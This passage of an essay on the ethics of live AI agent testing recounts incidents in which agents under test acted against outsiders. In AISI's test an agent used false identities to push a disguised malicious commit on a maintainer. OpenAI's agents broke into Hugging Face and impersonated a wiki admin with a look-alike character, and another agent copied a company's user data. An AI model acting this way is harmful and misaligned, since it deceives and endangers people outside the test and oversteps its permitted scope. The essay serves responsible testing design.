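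These grounds may let California avoid having to prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face, which is the hardest question in the criminal law. The state can argue instead that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards or ran dangerous tests. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. But an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests, or to surrender profits, could matter more to the company than the penalties.

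AISI has faced less legal pressure. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. When the incident became public, the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer questions about whether anyone had contacted the police or was considering legal action, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

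## The ethics of tests that touch real people

A tester can stay within the law and still wrong people who never agreed to take part in a test. In AISI's July test, the open-source maintainer had to review and reject a disguised bug fix while two false identities pressed for its release. The maintainer could not have known that a government institute had started the agent.

The agent also made the student who warned the maintainer doubt himself. The student, Sinan Can Demir, had been looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections (Reuters, 2026). Both of the agent's accounts argued in detail that he was wrong, which he told Reuters "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by it. He thought he was arguing with a human until AISI contacted him. AISI found no real-world harm,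 but that finding leaves out the time these people lost and the doubt the agent caused.

The tests also affected people who had no contact with an agent. When Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems, it copied data about the company's users. Those users had given the company their details for its own purposes, and some may never learn that an agent under test copied their data. Anthropic (2026) wrote in September that it had notified all affected parties, but did not say whether these included individual users.

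### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. It kept the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guide to research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (a fair balance of benefit and harm) and justice. It added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

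American research rules protect "human subjects", meaning people whom a researcher interacts with to obtain data or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A tester could argue that the maintainer was not a subject, because the test studied the agent. Dittrich and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking whether the research could harm people, even people it does not study. By that standard, the principles apply to any agent test that might reach outsiders.

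Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Researchers have to explain the risks in terms people understand, and people must be free to refuse or to withdraw later. An ethics board can waive consent under the American rules if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without it;
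- the researchers give people relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

AISI's test would probably have failed the first and third conditions. The agent tried to put malware into software that other people use, which is more than a minimal risk. An agent could also solve either cyber range without the open internet, so AISI could have run the test without exposing anyone.

Beneficence requires researchers to estimate the possible harm to everyone involved, reduce it and prepare for what may still go wrong. They must then weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to society, not to themselves. In an example from *The Menlo Report* that resembles an agent test, a researcher runs live malware to study it and may accidentally infect other people's computers. A review board would compare that risk with the value of the knowledge gained and with the infections and crashes that users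 already experience.

AISI could similarly argue that criminals already send maintainers malicious contributions, but its test had almost no protections for outsiders, whereas the malware researcher in the example has several layers of protection. AISI accepts that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Under the principle of justice, researchers should not burden people merely because they are easy to reach, and the people they burden should be likely to share in the benefits. The fourth principle requires researchers to check the relevant laws and contracts, including a platform's rules, beforehand, and then to be open about their methods and answer for the results. AISI and the companies did better on openness than on checking beforehand. For example, AISI disclosed its incident promptly but had not kept its agents within GitHub's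 terms of service.

### Two experiments that deceived people on purpose

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel by disguising them as small repairs, which they called "hypocrite commits". They submitted flawed code in August 2020 and published a paper about it the following February, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports five submissions from two false accounts, including one ordinary bug fix. The researchers had planned to warn the maintainers before a flawed change could enter the kernel.

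The University of Minnesota's ethics board became involved in the Linux project only after the project had caused controversy, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*. The board then decided that this type of project did not need its review, as is usual for computer science experiments. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, said he "was not happy to have this pointed out to me after the fact."

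In April 2021, after suspicious contributions from a separate University of Minnesota project, Linux banned the university from contributing. At the Linux Foundation's request, the researchers disclosed every flawed submission and withdrew their paper. In their apology on the Linux kernel mailing list, they promised that future work would meet the community's expectations as well as the ethics board's requirements. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department separately apologised for the "extra work" caused by an "inappropriately designed" project.

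That extra work went far beyond reading five submissions. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the foundation's advisory board reviewed every known earlier contribution by the paper's authors that Linux had accepted. The board also recommended working with researchers to write a guide to good practice.

University of Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over roughly four months, they used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred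 from their earlier posts. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the experiment's accounts took on false identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. iAfrica reported that the researchers' instructions falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. Anthropic's prompts also contained a false statement that made harmful actions look acceptable, but Anthropic made it by mistake.

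Unlike the Minnesota project, this one had an ethics review before it began. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a faculty committee had reviewed a project of four studies, one of which used chatbots in online forums. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

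The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they complained to the university. The main objection was the lack of consent. The university stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee promised a stricter process that would include coordinating with online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

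### Planned deception and unintended actions

Mythos 5 sent disguised malicious code to an open-source project under a false name, much as the Minnesota researchers had. Critics of the Minnesota and Zurich studies objected to the researchers' decision to experiment on people without asking them. Nobody at AISI decided to deceive the maintainer, but AISI was at fault for exposing people to a risk it should have controlled.

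Such an incident is just as hard on the people it affects as an intended one, and the harm can be harder to limit. In Zurich, a researcher read each comment before it went online. The Minnesota researchers knew which submissions contained flaws and whom to warn. In AISI's test, the agent chose the target and the lies, and nobody read its messages before they went out. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI's agents similarly posed as an administrator of the German wiki, using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e" in the account name.

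The Zurich researchers could have asked for consent by telling volunteers that some comments might come from an AI, but AISI couldn't ask in July because it hadn't foreseen the agent's action. Testers still have a duty to prevent unforeseen actions and to repair the damage if prevention fails.

How much blame testers deserve depends on what they could have foreseen. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argues that describing agents as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. AISI's decision to leave the connection open was one of them. Its test began four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that agents under test might break into an outside company to solve a task.

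AISI had little time to absorb that warning, and OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier that AISI's test didn't have. Testers have had much more warning since. If they now give a strong hacking agent an open connection without a live monitor, they are choosing to expose strangers to a known danger, which puts them closer to the Minnesota researchers than AISI was.

### Whether the public would meet the behaviour first

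The main argument for accepting some risk to outsiders is that dangerous behaviour will otherwise appear first among the public, where nobody is looking for it. AISI likewise says its purpose is to find such behaviour so that people can address it before developers widely deploy more capable models.

The July incident did produce useful knowledge. AISI searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported, and found the same tendency in GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests before the model's release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the behaviour should be taken "extremely seriously" because it has appeared at several developers despite their strong financial incentives to prevent it.

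However, a milder case was already public. Early in 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*. This supports the claim that agents will mistreat people outside tests, but it also means testers didn't need a live experiment to think of the danger. The Minnesota project had demonstrated disguised malicious contributions years earlier, and testers could have combined the two ideas in a simulation before July.

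It is also unclear how much of what happened in July the public would have faced without the testing. AISI says that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The classifiers on public versions might have stopped the attack, so a test without them doesn't show that ordinary users were about to suffer the same harm.

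Testers can usually run a sealed or simulated test instead of a live one, but people who make this argument also tend to compare a live test with no test at all. If, for example, sealed and simulated tests revealed 90 of every 100 dangerous tendencies and live tests revealed 95, only the extra five could justify the added risk to outsiders. The difference may be larger in some tests for the technical reasons that favor live access, and some agents often suspect they are in a simulation. But researchers can now replay real incidents without contacting anyone again.

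Even a large public benefit does not replace consent. A doctor may not try an experimental drug on a stranger without consent just because the result would help future patients. *The Menlo Report* allows for research with more than minimal risk, but the consent rules it follows do not let a review board waive consent for such research.

The burden of these tests also falls on the wrong people. The AI developer gets a safer product and the evaluator gets a finding. The maintainer of a project that the agent attacks has to deal with the attack personally, but benefits no more than any other member of the public. Open-source developers are especially exposed. Many are unpaid, and their work and often their contact details are public, so an agent with open internet access will tend to find them before it finds someone with a security team.

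The argument can justify tests that still carry a small risk of accident after serious precautions, but it can't justify using strangers when volunteers could replace them or when a test with simulated people would answer the same question.

### Safeguards

The table shows which safeguards were in place, based on what AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly. They may have taken other steps in private.

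| Safeguard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Volunteers as targets | None described; AI models play the people in simulated tests |
| Advance agreement with a platform | None described; AISI contacted GitHub after the attack |
| Independent ethics review | None described; Anthropic's August conditions for evaluators do not mention it |
| Stop rule | Weak before July; Anthropic now requires a monitor that ends runs outside their scope, and AISI has added live monitoring |
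| Notice | All three sent notices after their incidents |
| Apology | None in their first public accounts |
| Compensation | No payments described; OpenAI gave Hugging Face practical help |

Testers could recruit volunteer developers who agree that an agent may try to deceive them at some point in the next few months. Companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails. Each volunteer could maintain a realistic project that nobody else uses, so that accepting malicious code would infect no one. People who expect a trick will be more suspicious than usual, so this is a poor way to measure how often deception succeeds. Their suspicion matters less if testers only want to know whether the agent attempts it. Testers would still have to block the agent's access to everyone else, because it might choose a target who hadn't volunteered.

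Dittrich and colleagues suggest that a network's owner may sometimes consent on users' behalf when it isn't practical to ask every user. GitHub could host an isolated copy of its service for tests, or provide a contact who can suspend an agent's accounts immediately. It could not fairly agree to malware on a maintainer's behalf, because this kind of consent suits only minimal risks. The Zurich case shows that testers may need to ask the community as well as the company.

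The Minnesota ethics board looked at the project too late and treated it as outside its remit. The Zurich committee could not enforce its advice. A useful board would review a test before the first run, ask whether it could harm outsiders, and have the power to refuse it. It would also need members who understand agents. *The Menlo Report* warns that boards without computing expertise may wrongly exempt risky studies.

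A board could approve a type of test for models up to a certain capability, with set limits on network access, and review its approval when any of these changed. It would not have to approve thousands of runs one by one. American rules require at least a yearly review of research with more than minimal risk, but models improve too quickly for that to be enough, as AISI found with open connections. The institute's technical lead and senior responsible owner can revisit their decisions sooner, but they have an interest in the test going ahead.

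Before a run, testers should set a stop rule that lists what will end it, such as an attempt to message a real person or log in to an outside account. The person on duty should be able to stop the test without asking the team that needs the results. After a stop, similar tests should pause until someone has found the cause. OpenAI's staff had a warning in June, but no rule required them to act on it.

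A tester can prepare a list of contacts and a draft message before the first run, to notify people the agent affects. The message should say that an AI agent was responsible, identify its accounts and files, and list any data it read and any passwords the recipient should change. AISI contacted the maintainer and Demir, according to SC Media. The risk of upsetting people is a weak reason not to tell them about a deception that involved malicious code they may still have on their computers, though researchers sometimes cite that risk when arguing against disclosure.

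Notifying users whose records an agent copied is harder, because the tester may not have their contact details, and searching the copied data for those details would intrude on them further. A better approach is to give the company an exact list of the affected records and pay for it to inform its users. The tester should then delete the records from its transcripts once investigators no longer need them.

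**Apology and compensation.** The Minnesota department's apology is a reasonable model because it named both the faulty design and the work it had caused. An apology only for the agent's behaviour would leave out people's decisions. OpenAI says it contributed to Hugging Face's review of the attack and gave the company access to its models for defensive work. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, welcomed the collaboration and said he believed there had been "no malicious intent".

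A maintainer or a student has far less bargaining power than Hugging Face. Testers could offer such people a fixed hourly payment without requiring them to prove fault, since the law often provides nothing for lost time. At $100 an hour, someone who spent 20 hours dealing with an agent would receive $2,000. OpenAI gave its outside reviewers model use worth about 200 times as much.
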